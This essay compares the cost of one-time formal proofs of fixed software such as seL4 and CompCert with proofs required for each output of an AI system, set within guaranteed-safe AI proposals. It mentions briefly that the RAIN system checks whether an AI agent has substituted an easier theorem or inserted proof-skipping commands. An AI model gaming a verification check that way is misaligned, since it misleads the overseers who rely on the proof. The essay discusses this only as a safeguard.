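# One-Time Proofs of Fixed Software and Recurring Proofs of AI Outputs: How Their Costs Compare

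## The difference between a one-time proof and a proof for every output

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written requirement. It has existed for decades but remains a specialist trade, mostly because the proofs cost so much. Its best-known successes, the operating-system kernel seL4 and the C compiler CompCert, are fixed pieces of software. Their developers paid for the proofs, and everyone who has run a copy since has benefited. Some AI safety researchers now want a gate that lets an AI system's proposed action, plan or piece of code take effect only with a proof that it is safe. Because an AI system keeps producing new outputs, the cost of finding a proof could recur with each one. Whether it does depends mostly on what the proof is about and how often people use the thing it covers.

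### Specifications, proofs and the tools that handle them

A specification is a precise mathematical statement of what a program must do or must never do. The specification for a sorting program must require that the output is in ascending order and that it contains exactly the items of the input. Without the second requirement, a program that always returns an empty list would pass. A proof is a chain of logical steps showing that the program meets its specification on every possible input. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), an article from the project behind Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, contrasts proof with testing, which covers only the cases that somebody tried.

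Engineers break the task into proof obligations, which are single logical claims such as "this index never runs past the end of the array". They can prove these with a proof assistant or an automated solver. In a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), a person or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. An automated solver, such as Z3 or CVC5, searches for the proof on its own. *The Prover Is the Judge*, a 2026 paper on AI agents that write security software, relies on solvers of this kind. When a solver proves an obligation, the code meets that part of its specification for all inputs. When it fails, the programmer gets an error message, often with a counterexample, which is an input that breaks the claim. A solver can also run out of time, which leaves it unknown whether the claim is true.

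The kernel of a proof assistant, which checks the proofs, is deliberately small. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025), a blog post that forecasts a mainstream future for formal verification, calls it virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past such a checker. That is a little strong, since developers have found and fixed bugs in the kernels of Lean, HOL Light and Rocq that let false statements through. The kernel is part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the proof to mean what it appears to mean. The trusted base also includes the specification, the hardware and the assumptions about the hardware.

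### Why finding a proof can cost far more than checking one

Checking a finished proof is mechanical. The kernel reads each step and confirms that a rule of logic permits it. Finding the proof means choosing the steps. If a prover has ten possible moves at each point and the shortest proof is eight moves long, a blind search faces 100 million sequences, while the kernel reads eight lines. Real provers do not search blindly, and good guesses about the next move eliminate most of those sequences, but making the guesses also takes computation.

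There is a sharper version of this in logic. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, start from the fact that checking a candidate proof takes a number of steps that can be bounded in advance. Searching for a proof has no such bound, because an exhaustive search eventually finds a proof if one exists but otherwise runs forever. With a budget, the search always stops and any proof it finds is valid, but it may stop before reaching a proof that exists. Kang and Kim prove that better proposals don't remove this problem. Wherever no procedure can decide in general which statements have proofs, any computable proposer with any computable budget will fail to find proofs for infinitely many statements that have them.

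The theorem is about all statements taken together, and engineers can avoid it by keeping to a class of problems with a known bound on the search. So it gives no reason to expect that a typical proof will take a lot of computation to find. But it does mean that nobody can set a general limit on the computation needed to find a proof, as they can for checking one.

In practice, proofs are hard to produce even in cases the theorem does not rule out. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) points to three recent benchmarks, VERINA, CLEVER and AlgoVeri, on which language models find it considerably harder to generate proofs than to generate code. The paper adds that a checker returns only "accept" or "reject", so every accepted proof certifies its program equally well, and a prover may as well look for the cheapest. For fixed software, however,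 engineers who must repair a proof after each change want one they can read. A proof about a script that runs once and is then discarded needs no upkeep, so it does not have to be readable.

Checking a machine-written proof also takes compute, and it involves more than running the kernel. *RAIN* (2026), a system in which AI agents write Rocq proofs about software, does not rely on the agent's report of success. It runs the checker on the whole project, then compares the theorem with the version on file from before the agent started, because an agent could otherwise succeed by proving something easier. It also rejects files that contain proof-skipping commands or new axioms. These checks take little compute. Rechecking a program takes more with solver-based tools, because the solver has to run again. In the training environment of *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026),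 verification accounts for most of the cost, and each call to the verifier has a time limit. One of its verifiers was so slow to start that the researchers kept copies running between calls, which cut the delay per call roughly tenfold.

### The guaranteed-safe AI framework

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, groups a family of existing proposals under the name "guaranteed safe AI". It argues that testing can find failures but doesn't set a firm upper limit on the remaining risk, and that developers of dangerous AI systems should provide a quantitative guarantee, as regulators require for aircraft and nuclear plants. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "guaranteed safety by design" among its research areas.

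The framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what the modellers do not know. A safety specification sets out which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate, which gives outsiders auditable evidence that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. If the world model is wrong, even a flawless proof does not show that the system is safe in practice.

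Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formal version. A policy π takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what follows, because the modellers may not know the exact probabilities. The specification ψ assigns each pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a vehicle goes a year without a collision. The verifier V computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible range.

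One example is code translation. A language model translates a program from C to Rust, and the specification requires that the two programs behave alike and that the new one be free of certain classes of security flaw. The world model consists of constraints on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. The old program supplies much of the specification, but each translated program needs a new proof of equivalence.

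Formal proofs are at the strict end of a range of verification methods. The authors grade verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof concise enough for people to read. They say that strong guarantees need level 8 or above. Level 8 is systematic testing with a known bound on how much remains untested. Level 9, which includes formal proof, gives a sound upper limit on the probability of failure. They think level 9 is enough for formal proofs because people need to understand only the checker, which can be a few hundred lines long.

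They concede that even simple guarantees about software impose a very high burden today, and they hope that AI systems of limited capability will take over much of the labour. They argue that an expensive precaution acts as a "safety tax", which gives developers a reason to skip it. Developers must pay for rigorous testing again with every new AI system, whereas good specifications and scalable proof methods, once available, would let them verify each new system at a much lower marginal cost. This argument is about spreading costs across AI systems. It doesn't address whether costs can also be spread across the millions of outputs of a single system, although the same paper describes it as a core feature that the verifier must approve any output before it reaches the world.

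### Where a proof can attach

The formal definition ties the guarantee to a policy, meaning the AI system. The prose is looser and allows a proof that "the AI system (or its output)" meets the specification. Allowing proofs of outputs makes an enormous difference to costs.

A proof about the AI system itself would cover everything the system ever does, but a modern system's behaviour comes out of training, and nobody can yet write a general proof about it. Moon and Varshney (2026) conclude in *Containment Verification* that no method that acts on the AI itself gives a guarantee for all cases, because each relies on some property of learned behaviour that nobody has formally verified. The *Singapore Consensus* mentions distilling part of what a system has learned into ordinary code and verifying the code as a way around this. The approach is limited, as its own example shows, because a physicist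 can usually program a rocket-steering algorithm that she has discovered, but not the image processing by which she recognises her mother.

Engineers can instead prove something about a component between the AI system and the world. Moon and Varshney treat the AI as a procedure that may return any action whose type is on a fixed list, and prove that the surrounding software lets only permitted effects through, whichever action it returns. Such a proof still holds if the model becomes more capable. But it covers only effects that pass through the software, and only properties that can be judged from the action and the state of the system, so it doesn't cover whether an answer is truthful.

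The remaining option is a proof about each output. The paper *ai coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* describes a "proof oracle", a fixed checker that accepts a program only if it comes with a machine-checkable derivation of its specification. It also identifies a "prover-limited zone" of tasks, in which the program passes its tests but the prover finds no proof within the budget. A gate that requires a proof has to reject such a program even though it may be safe, and the operator has already spent compute on the search.

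Dalrymple and colleagues suggest an arrangement in between, in which a system could run for a limited period and then shut down, or fall back to a safe mode, unless a fresh verification succeeds. A shorter period makes each proof easier but requires more proofs, so it could raise or lower the total cost.

### Three costs that share the name "verification tax"

People who complain of a verification tax may mean that verified code runs more slowly. A proof adds no instructions to a program, but developers sometimes choose simpler, slower code because they can prove things about it, or add checks that run every time. If a verified program takes 110 milliseconds and an unverified alternative takes 100, every run takes 10% longer, even though the proof was done only once.

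They may instead mean the effort that goes into the proof. The usual measure is a burden ratio, the cost of proving a program divided by the cost of producing it without a proof. *please measure verification burden*, a LessWrong post by a proof engineer, gives a hypothetical example in which an AI agent spends 100 tokens (the units of text by which providers bill for language model use) on a program and 1,000 on its proof, for a ratio of 10. The author expects the ratio to vary by a factor of 3 to 10 between problems in one application area and by 10 to 100 between areas, but calls this intuition, having measured only toy problems.

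A proof search that takes two weeks delays the release of a fixed program once. If each output must be proved before it is released, the user waits every time. A system that must act within a second can't use a proof that takes ten minutes, even if the proof costs only a cent.

The literature blurs these further by using "verification tax" for different things. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) defines it as the cost of automated testing, review, security work and rework divided by the cost of generating the code. This definition does not include formal proof. The paper's evidence is mostly about delay. It cites a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, in which autonomous coding agents raised the number of saved code changes by 180% but the number of releases by only 30%. *The Verification Tax* (2026) uses the phrase for the labelled data that auditors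 need to measure the errors of an accurate AI system. A percentage quoted as a verification tax is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which cost it measures.

### The cost formulas

For fixed software, the proof cost per use is

(F + k·M) / N

where F is the cost of the first proof, M the cost of proving the program again after a change, k the number of changes and N the number of uses. Take invented figures. The first proof costs $1,000,000, each of 10 later changes costs $50,000 to re-prove, and people run the program a billion times. The proof then costs 0.15 cents per run. N does nearly all the work here, but k can undo it: with 1,000 changes instead of 10, the figure is 5.1 cents, and almost all of it is maintenance.

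For an output that needs its own proof, the cost per use is

(σ + a·s + c) / u

Here σ is the cost of stating what this output must satisfy, a the number of search attempts, s the cost of one attempt, c the cost of the final check and u the number of times anyone uses the output. Suppose an AI agent writes a short script to tidy one customer's files. Stating which files the script must leave alone costs $1, the prover makes 20 attempts at 10 cents each, and the check costs one cent, for a total of $3.01. If the script runs once, u is 1 and the cost per use is also $3.01. A billion such scripts cost $3.01 billion, because producing more of them does not lower the price of any one.

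If the customer keeps the script and runs it 1,000 times, the cost falls to about 0.3 cents per run, and the script has become a small piece of fixed software. The difference between the two cases therefore depends much more on reuse than on whether a person or an AI system wrote the code.

The product a·s is a simplification. The system in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* treats each proving action as having its own cost and an uncertain result, and decides at each point which one is worth taking. The number of attempts needed is also uncertain. If each has a 5% chance of success, independently of the others, the prover needs 20 on average. An operator who stops after 20 attempts rejects about 36% of the outputs the prover could eventually prove, and one who stops after 60 still rejects about 5%. Attempts at the same hard problem probably tend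 to fail together, which would make these percentages higher.

*VERITAS* (2026), a search method for the proof assistant Lean, found additional proofs on its benchmark for two to three cents each, and a full run cost less than one cent per theorem. These low figures for a·s come from inexpensive models working on theorems that somebody had already stated, so σ was zero.

When engineers prove a gate once and then use it on every output, the cost per output is

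G/N + c

where G is the cost of proving the gate, N the number of outputs that pass through it and c the cost of running the gate on one output. If the proof costs $2,000,000, a billion outputs go through and each pass costs a tenth of a cent, the total is 0.3 cents per output. As N grows the first term shrinks towards nothing and c remains. In this formula c pays for running a test, for example whether a file lies in a permitted folder, and nobody searches for a proof at that point. Changes to the gate add k·M to G, as they do for any other program.

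With these invented numbers, the gate becomes cheaper than separate proofs after about 665,000 single-use outputs. This assumes that the gate can enforce the same property that the separate proofs would establish, which is uncertain for many properties.

A one-time cost can also replace part of a recurring cost. *please measure verification burden* points out that in a narrow enough field, engineers can always write special-purpose proof tactics, small programs that automate common steps. Engineers write the tactics once, and every later proof in that field needs fewer or cheaper attempts. The tactics are of little use outside the field.

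## What the seL4 and CompCert proofs cost, and what they still cost

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that decides which programs may use which memory and devices. A team at NICTA, an Australian research centre, designed it and in July 2009 finished proving that its C code does what its specification requires. CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues wrote and proved in Coq, now called Rocq. People tend to quote one number for each project, such as 25 person-years for seL4, and to treat it as the whole price. The published record has several numbers for each, and both teams went on spending after the first proof was finished.

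### The seL4 figures

Klein et al. (2009) report 8,700 lines of C and about 200,000 lines of Isabelle proof for seL4, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code. The team used 110,000 lines to prove that an executable model of the kernel does only what an abstract specification allows, and another 55,000 to prove that the C code does only what the executable model allows. Frameworks, libraries and automatically generated proofs make up the rest.

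Effort is a better guide to a proof's cost than length. A person-year is one person's full-time work for a year. Klein et al. (2014), which gives fuller accounts, reports that the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years to design and write, including a prototype in the language Haskell, and that the correctness proof took 20.5. The team spent 9 of those on frameworks, proof tools and libraries that other projects can reuse, and 11.5 on seL4's own specifications and proofs. They expected that proving a second kernel by the same method would take only 6 person-years.

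The burden ratio therefore depends on what one includes. It is 9.3 with all the proof work, 5.2 without the reusable tools, and 3 in the team's forecast for a second kernel. The 2.2 person-years for the kernel may also understate the effort of ordinary development, because the second proof step uncovered 144 defects in the C code that a project without a proof would have had to find by testing or leave in place.

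The figure of 25 person-years comes from Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, and includes design, documentation and programming as well as proof. A trade article claimed that this kind of development costs about 25 times as much as development with no verification, testing or quality assurance. Gernot Heiser, who leads the group, wondered on the seL4 mailing list where the factor came from. Toby (2015), a NICTA colleague, replied that somebody might have reached it by comparing the 25 person-years with the one person-year it might take to write a simple kernel. He thought the comparison with untested code was meaningless and pointed readers to the 2014 paper.

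Klein et al. put the combined cost of the kernel and its proof at $362 per line of code, or about $3.1 million in total. The 2009 paper had compared the project with an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 per line for certifying software to the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard. Five years later the team corrected that figure to $1,000, attributing the error to a typo. By the corrected figure, seL4 cost a little over a third as much per line as conventional certification, rather than less than a twenty-fifth.

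These sums paid for a proof with stated gaps. In 2009 the team assumed that the C compiler and the hardware were correct, and they did not verify 1,200 lines of start-up code or about 600 lines of assembly. They proved only that the C code matches its specification. They later proved, at extra cost, that the kernel keeps programs' data private and that the compiled binary matches the C.

### The CompCert figures

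CompCert took much less work than seL4. In 2009 it consisted of 42,000 lines of Coq, excluding comments and blank lines, and had taken about three person-years. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, divides the lines into about 6,000 for the compiler itself, 4,000 for mathematical definitions of the languages it translates between, and 32,000 for the proof that a compiled program behaves as its source does. That is a little over five lines of proof per line of compiler, compared with 23 for seL4. Part of the gap probably exists because Leroy wrote the compiler in Coq's own programming language, which Coq can reason about directly, whereas the seL4 team first had to build a mathematical model of C.

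The three person-years for CompCert cover programming and proof together, with no separate count for reusable tools, so nobody can compute a burden ratio from them. The verified part of the compiler came after a parser, a type-checker and a program that simplified the C source, and before the assembler and linker. For one hard step, assigning variables to the processor's registers, Leroy used unverified code and proved only a small checker that tests the code's answer at each compilation.

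### The cost of changing a verified kernel

The cost formula for fixed software in the previous section includes the term k·M, where k is the number of changes and M is the effort to prove the software again after each one. In both papers, the seL4 team say they cannot quantify M in general, but they published the effort for several changes.

| Change to seL4 | Work on the kernel | Work on the proof |
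|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | about 1 day | 2 to 3 days |
| New system call that batches existing calls | 1 day | less than a week |
| Special route for the commonest messages between programs | not reported | 5 person-months |
| Redesigned scheduler | not reported | 9 person-months |
| Reply capabilities | under 5% of the code | about 1 person-year |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |

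For small changes, the proof takes a few times as long as the programming. The proof effort for larger changes is harder to predict because of the invariants, which are statements about the kernel's data that must be true before and after every call to the kernel. Some are simple, for example that no object sits at memory address zero, while others connect distant parts of the system. The team proved more than 150 invariants, which took 80% of the effort in the first proof step. Every operation must preserve every invariant, so a new operation requires a proof for each existing invariant, and a new invariant requires one for each existing operation. Isabelle can do many of these proofs automatically, and the team's time goes into the rest.

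Reply capabilities show how a small change to seL4 can require a lot of proof work. A capability is a token that lets its holder use an object, such as a piece of memory. When one program sends another a request, the kernel now creates a single-use capability for the reply and deletes it once the reply has been sent. Before this change, the kernel created and deleted capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions. Doing so during requests and replies meant proving those conditions on many new paths through the code, and Klein et al. found that some did not hold there. They had to write special-case proofs or alter existing invariants, then re-prove the altered invariants for the whole kernel.

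Verification also saved some work. In one case the invariants showed that a 20-line optimisation needed only one line. Klein et al. add that fixes for implementation bugs, otherwise a frequent kind of change, no longer occur in the verified code. But the effort of proof made the team slower to accept changes. Developers tried modifications in an experimental branch and moved them into the main kernel only after discussing them with the people who would have to repair the proof. When the 2014 paper appeared, some changes were still waiting to be moved.

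### Security, new processors and upkeep

Klein et al. list a total of 8.5 person-years of work after July 2009, equal to 41% of the original 20.5. Security proofs took 4.1, a proof about the compiled binary took 2, a further specification for setting up systems took 2, and the special message route took 0.4. Most of this effort went into new theorems, and the first proof made some of them much easier to prove. The team needed only 7.4 person-months to prove that no program can modify data without authority, because they could prove it for the short abstract specification and use the correctness proof to extend the result to the C code.

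Proving confidentiality, the guarantee that programs can read only what they have a right to read, took 40.7 person-months. The team estimates that proving it directly on the C code would have taken at least 20 person-years. They spent 18.5 of the 40.7 person-months removing certain free choices from the abstract specification and repairing the old correctness proofs to match. Proving a new theorem can therefore require repairs to old proofs even when the code stays nearly the same.

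These papers allow a rough estimate of upkeep alone. The specification change, the special message route, the redesigned scheduler and a smaller scheduler change for the confidentiality proof took a total of about 34 person-months, or 2.9 person-years, between mid-2009 and early 2014. That is about 14% of the original proof effort, or 3% a year. The true figure must be higher, because the team did not itemise routine repairs.

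Moving to other processors took more work. The 2009 theorem applied to one ARM processor design, although a version for Intel's x86 processors was already in progress. Trustworthy Systems' *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel* lists ARM's hardware support for virtual machines and Intel's x64 among the platforms the group has covered since, along with many new kernel features, but doesn't report how much effort they took. Heiser, on his blog microkerneldude, describes extending the binary proof to another type of processor as more than a port, and puts the correctness proofs at hundreds of thousands of lines, most of them hand-written. Users on a processor don't have the guarantee until somebody proves a version for it, so N, the number of uses over which the cost spreads, should include only uses of proved versions.

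The Australian government paid for much of the original work through NICTA. Proofcraft, a company that members of the proof team founded, now does much of the upkeep, and the seL4 Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, collects membership fees to support the kernel. Because seL4 is open source, most of its users contribute to neither. If a million devices ran the verified version (a number chosen only for illustration), the original proof would cost $2.84 per device at the 2014 rate of about $139,000 per person-year, and a change as awkward as the reply capabilities would add 14 cents.

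### The objection of De Millo, Lipton and Perlis

Thirty years before seL4's proof, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that the need to keep changing programs would make formal verification hard to justify. A "sufficiently fanatical researcher", they wrote, might spend two or three years verifying an important program that would never change. Leroy's three person-years on CompCert come close to this. But real programs have to change, and De Millo, Lipton and Perlis saw no reason to believe that verifying a modified program would be any easier than verifying the original. They based this on what they called the discontinuous nature of programming. An engineer who makes a beam slightly thicker can expect a bridge of about the same strength, but a programmer who changes one character may get a program that does something entirely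 different.

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied in a letter to the editor the same year. He later wrote that the paper made some excellent observations but reached wrong conclusions about verification. He also thought it set up a false choice between sensible engineers who ignored verification and naive enthusiasts who expected far too much of it.

The seL4 record contradicts the objection if it is taken literally. The largest change in the table altered 12% of the Haskell prototype and added 37%, and proving it took about 32% of the time the team had spent on verification until then. Adding reply capabilities took 17% of the original proof effort. Both percentages imply a base of roughly five or six person-years, so Klein et al. seem to have compared the changes with the seL4 proof as it stood at the time. As shares of the full 20.5 person-years, they would be 10% or less.

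A weaker form of the objection fits the evidence better. The reply capabilities' share of the proof effort was more than three times their share of the code, and nobody could have predicted this from the size of the change. Donaldson cites them as the kind of problem that De Millo and colleagues anticipated. The published cases are also favourable, because the people who repaired the proofs had recently written them. A team that inherited 200,000 lines of somebody else's proof would probably need more effort.

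I think the 1979 paper did not foresee how much easier machine checking makes it to repair a proof. After each change to seL4, an automated suite rechecks all the proofs and identifies the parts that no longer hold, so the engineers can leave the rest alone. With a proof on paper, someone would have to reread the whole argument to find out what the change had broken.

CompCert's record is less detailed but also shows continuing effort. By 2011, the development had grown by 8,000 lines and one person-year, to 50,000 lines and four person-years (Leroy, *Verifying a compiler*, 2011). This growth came with an extension of the verified part to more of C, including expressions that change a variable while computing a value, which unverified code had previously simplified away. The added effort was a third of the original within about two years, a higher rate than seL4's, though some or all of it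 went into the new coverage.

According to *A Compiler's Story*, a commentary on CompCert in *Communications of the ACM*, the proof was five to six times the size of the compiler and made it difficult to change the code significantly without breaking something. The compiler's division into passes reduces this difficulty somewhat. In 2009 it had 14 passes, each with its own specification and proof of 1,500 to 3,000 lines. An engineer who rewrites one pass can leave the other proofs unchanged if the pass's input and output languages stay the same.

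### When the code stays the same and the proof fails

A proof can also stop working when nobody has touched the program. This mostly affects solver-based tools, because the solver runs again at every check and uses rules of thumb to choose its steps. Renaming a variable or reordering two assertions can change those steps and make a proof that used to succeed fail. Donaldson reports that Amazon Web Services, a heavy user of Dafny, has seen verified code stop verifying after small, seemingly unrelated edits. On the company's verified authorization engine, the problem grew with the codebase until it delayed deployments.

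Upgrading the solver can do the same. Ochem (2026), in *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, describes a case from May 2026. He is the chief product officer of AdaCore, which sells tools for SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for proof. About seven years earlier he had proved some SPARK code that copies data securely between areas of memory. He had not changed the code and still considered it correct, but the latest prover could no longer prove it. He knew he could repair the proof by finding the failing checks, giving the prover more time, and adding or adjusting assertions to guide it. He expected this to take several days of concentrated work and had put it off for years.

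He gave the job to an AI agent, which completed it in about an hour with a few high-level hints. He then asked for a proof that the prover could find more easily, and the agent cut the time limit on each check from 600 seconds to 120. The prover took up most of the running time. The second request may matter more in the long run, because each later check of the same code will take less computation.

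This is one small example from a company that sells the prover, and Ochem gives no price for the agent's work. The repair was also easier than repairing the seL4 proof after reply capabilities were added. Ochem knew that the code was correct and had been proved before, and the assertions he had left in it contained most of the argument. The seL4 team found that some of the statements they were trying to prove were false and had to work out what to prove instead. An agent that can restore an old proof in an hour might take much longer to do that, or might fail.

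## The view that old cost figures are too low for AI outputs

The seL4 and CompCert teams continued to have costs after their first proofs, but always for the same two programs, which other people kept using. Someone who doubts that guaranteed-safe AI is affordable can argue that AI outputs are very different, and that the published figures make a proof requirement look much less expensive than it would be.

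1. The developers of past verified software paid for a proof and spread the cost over a very large number of uses.
2. A general AI system keeps producing new outputs, and people use many of them once or a few times.
3. A proof of one output does not cover the next, so each new output needs its own proof search.
4. The cost of requiring proofs from such a system therefore grows with the number of its outputs, and a figure such as "20 person-years for one kernel" or "a few percent slower" understates it.

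The two figures in the conclusion are wrong for different reasons. The first, 20 person-years or about $2.85 million, is a total that barely changes with the number of people who run the kernel. If each output of an AI system needed a $100 proof, the proofs would cost that much by about the 28,500th output. The second figure, a slowdown of a few percent, does not include the proof search.

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument. Parts of it are in print, mostly from people who draw a different conclusion.

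### The case for each premise

According to *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), an account of one person directing a fleet of AI models that write machine-checked proofs, formal verification has multiplied development costs for six decades. It has been practical for a compiler, a microkernel or a landmark theorem "and for little else". The paper doesn't connect this to reuse, but the examples are consistent with proofs being practical when their results are reused heavily. One proof of a kernel covers every call to it, which is about 31.5 billion calls a year on a device that makes 1,000 per second.

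Kleppmann argues that, for most systems, the expected cost of bugs has been lower than the expected cost of the proofs that would eliminate them. Reuse affects this comparison, because a program that runs a billion times has a billion chances to fail, while an output that runs once has only one. If that output has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, a $100 proof is worth buying only when the failure would cost more than $100,000. Kleppmann adds that users, rather than developers, bear the cost of bugs, so an operator may skip a proof even when its total benefit would exceed its cost.

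Proof also compares less favorably with testing when the output is short-lived. Galois, a company that sells formal verification, writes in *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods* that its clients must pay for specifications, proofs and training before they see any return, whereas a few cheap tests find bugs straight away. If an output is used only once, there is no later period in which that return could arrive.

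The claim that people use many AI outputs only once has some support from programmers. Willison (2026), who blogs about AI and programming, quotes the engineer Charity Majors as writing that in 2025 code went from something people treasured and reused to something "disposable and regenerable". For proofs, the regeneration matters more than the disposal. If a customer asks an AI system for the same weekly report every Monday and gets newly written code each time, one program that would have run 52 times a year becomes 52 programs that each run once. A proof of one program applies to another only if their code is identical.

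Another post by Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on asking for "bespoke single-use apps". This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Karpathy's example is a tool for tracking machine-learning experiments on a single project, which a researcher would probably open hundreds of times. Actions are a better example, though neither Majors nor Karpathy mentions them. When an AI agent sends a payment or changes a valve setting, it does so once, in circumstances that may not recur, and leaves nothing to reuse.

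Some advocates of formal methods accept that each output needs a proof. In a comment on the LessWrong post *limitations on formal verification for ai safety*, Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the guaranteed-safe AI paper with Dalrymple and Skalse, says he wants untrusted AI systems to produce control actions, code and designs together with proofs that they meet specified goals. The computer scientist Erik Meijer (2026), in *Return of the Theorem*, argues that operators should block each of an AI agent's actions until a formal check has shown it to be safe. But neither accepts the conclusion about cost. Omohundro expects AI systems to find proofs quickly and cheaply, and Meijer thinks automatic checks can be lightweight. A sceptic can agree that checking is cheap and still ask what it will cost to find the proofs when both the code and the requirement change with each output.

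### A break-even example

Suppose developers spend $4 million proving a program installed on a million devices, and an operator spends $100 proving one AI output. Excluding upkeep, checking and failed proof searches, the program's proof costs $4 per copy. If people use the AI output only once, its proof costs $100 per use, or 25 times as much. If they use it 25 times, its proof also costs $4 per use.

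That comparison favors the AI output, because it counts a copy of the program, with all its runs, as a single use. If each copy runs 10,000 times, the program's proof costs 0.04 cents per run, and the AI output has to run 250,000 times for its proof to cost as little per run.

| Uses of the AI output | Proof cost per use | Compared with $4 per copy | Compared with 0.04 cents per run |
|---|---|---|---|
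| 1 | $100 | 25 times as much | 250,000 times as much |
| 10 | $10 | 2.5 times as much | 25,000 times as much |
| 1,000 | 10 cents | one fortieth | 250 times as much |
| 100,000 | 0.1 cents | 1/4,000 | 2.5 times as much |

In general, the break-even number of uses is

C × N / F

where C is the price of the output's proof, F the price of the program's proof, and N the number of copies or runs over which developers spread F. Doubling C doubles the number of uses needed, and so does doubling N.

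### Costs that the $100 leaves out

The example assumes that every search succeeds. According to *The Prover Is the Judge*, diagnosing failed attempts is a good part of the work of verification. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on securing critical software, explains that diagnosis takes so long because the error message from a failed automated proof often doesn't show whether the code is wrong, the specification is too strict or the prover has taken a bad approach.

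Suppose a successful search costs $100 on average, the operator gives up on an output after spending $400, and one output in five reaches that limit. For 100 outputs, the operator spends $8,000 on the 80 that pass and another $8,000 on the 20 that don't, so each accepted output costs $200 instead of $100. This raises the break-even point against the $4 copy from 25 uses to 50.

Some of the 20 rejected outputs may be safe. If all of them are, and each would have been worth $500 to a customer, customers lose $10,000, or another $125 for each output that passes. The total is then $325 and the break-even point about 81 uses. This is an upper estimate, since the AI system could often try a different version that is easier to prove, and some failed searches will have caught a real error. The LessWrong post *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes a rough consensus among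 specialists, without hard data, that a bug in a proof is harder to fix than a bug in a program and more likely to mean that the theorem is false. But the post also warns that AI-written formal models can be correct and still very hard to prove anything about. An operator who must have a proof will therefore tend to favour outputs that are easy to prove, even when a better one exists.

Delay is harder to put a price on. *Djinnlang* (2026) describes a programming language in which the programmer writes a specification and a language model inside the compiler writes the code and its proof. One run, for a data-compression program, took six hours and cost $236 to turn 81 lines of specification into proved code. Someone who wants a compression program can wait six hours, but an AI agent in the middle of a task usually can't. The agent's waits also add up, because it must see the result of each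 step before choosing the next. A 30-second proof before each of 200 steps would add 100 minutes. More computers might shorten each proof search, but they cannot run the 200 searches at the same time.

In physical settings, the proof may also be out of date by the time it arrives. A proof that a car can safely change lanes depends on where the other cars are, and they will have moved after ten seconds. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that it is unsafe to switch off a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving, so such a system needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. The backup would also take over when a proof was late, and would presumably drive more cautiously.

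### Were the old costs really spread so widely?

The argument depends on verified software having many users. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives reasons to doubt that it does. seL4 and CompCert seem to be used in only a few safety-critical applications. miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol that secures web traffic, took ten years to develop and has far fewer users than its unverified rival OpenSSL. If the program with the $4 million proof in the example reached 10,000 devices instead of a million, its proof would cost $400 per copy, and the $100 proof would be cheaper from the first use. At 40,000 copies, the program's proof would also cost $100 per copy.

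Upkeep matters far less than the number of users. Upkeep of 3% a year, the low estimate for seL4, would add $1.20 per copy over ten years and move the break-even point only from 25 uses to 19.

The essay also describes a free-rider problem. Everyone who uses a shared library would benefit from a proof of it, but no single organisation has a strong reason to pay. Proofs of individual outputs largely avoid this problem because the customer who wants the output can be charged. Recurring proofs may therefore produce more verified software than one-time proofs, even if they cost more.

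### Will each search stay expensive?

The $100 figure is already uncertain. *Djinnlang* reports that two AI agents each wrote and proved the same three programs. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, took 21 hours and cost $1,026, including $666 for making the programs faster. Codex, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, took 33 minutes and cost an estimated $47. Each program therefore cost $342 with Claude Code and $16 with Codex, so the choice of agent alone moves the break-even point against the $4 copy from about 85 uses to 4. These prices include writing the code but not the time a person spent on the specification. Three programs are also too few to show what a typical output would cost.

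In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, John D. Cook says he had AI produce formal proofs to check his work for a short, one-off blog post, which he would never have done if it had meant paying somebody a week's salary. He also estimates that people would need 132,800 hours to formalise a 166-page OpenAI paper that OpenAI verified in Lean in 17 hours. He calls this a fall in cost of four orders of magnitude, but he is comparing hours of human work with elapsed hours and leaving out what OpenAI spent on computing.

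Cheaper search helps the makers of fixed software too. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how two researchers used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating-system kernel written for teaching. They paid less than $3,000 for Claude subscriptions, plus the rent of some cloud machines. xv6 is a much simpler target than seL4, and a flat subscription can hide the real price of the computing. The agents read 171.8 billion tokens from the provider's cache, which would cost about $86,000 at an illustrative 50 cents per million. Even $86,000 spread over a million copies is less than 9 cents each, and a $100 output would need more than 1,100 uses to cost as little per use.

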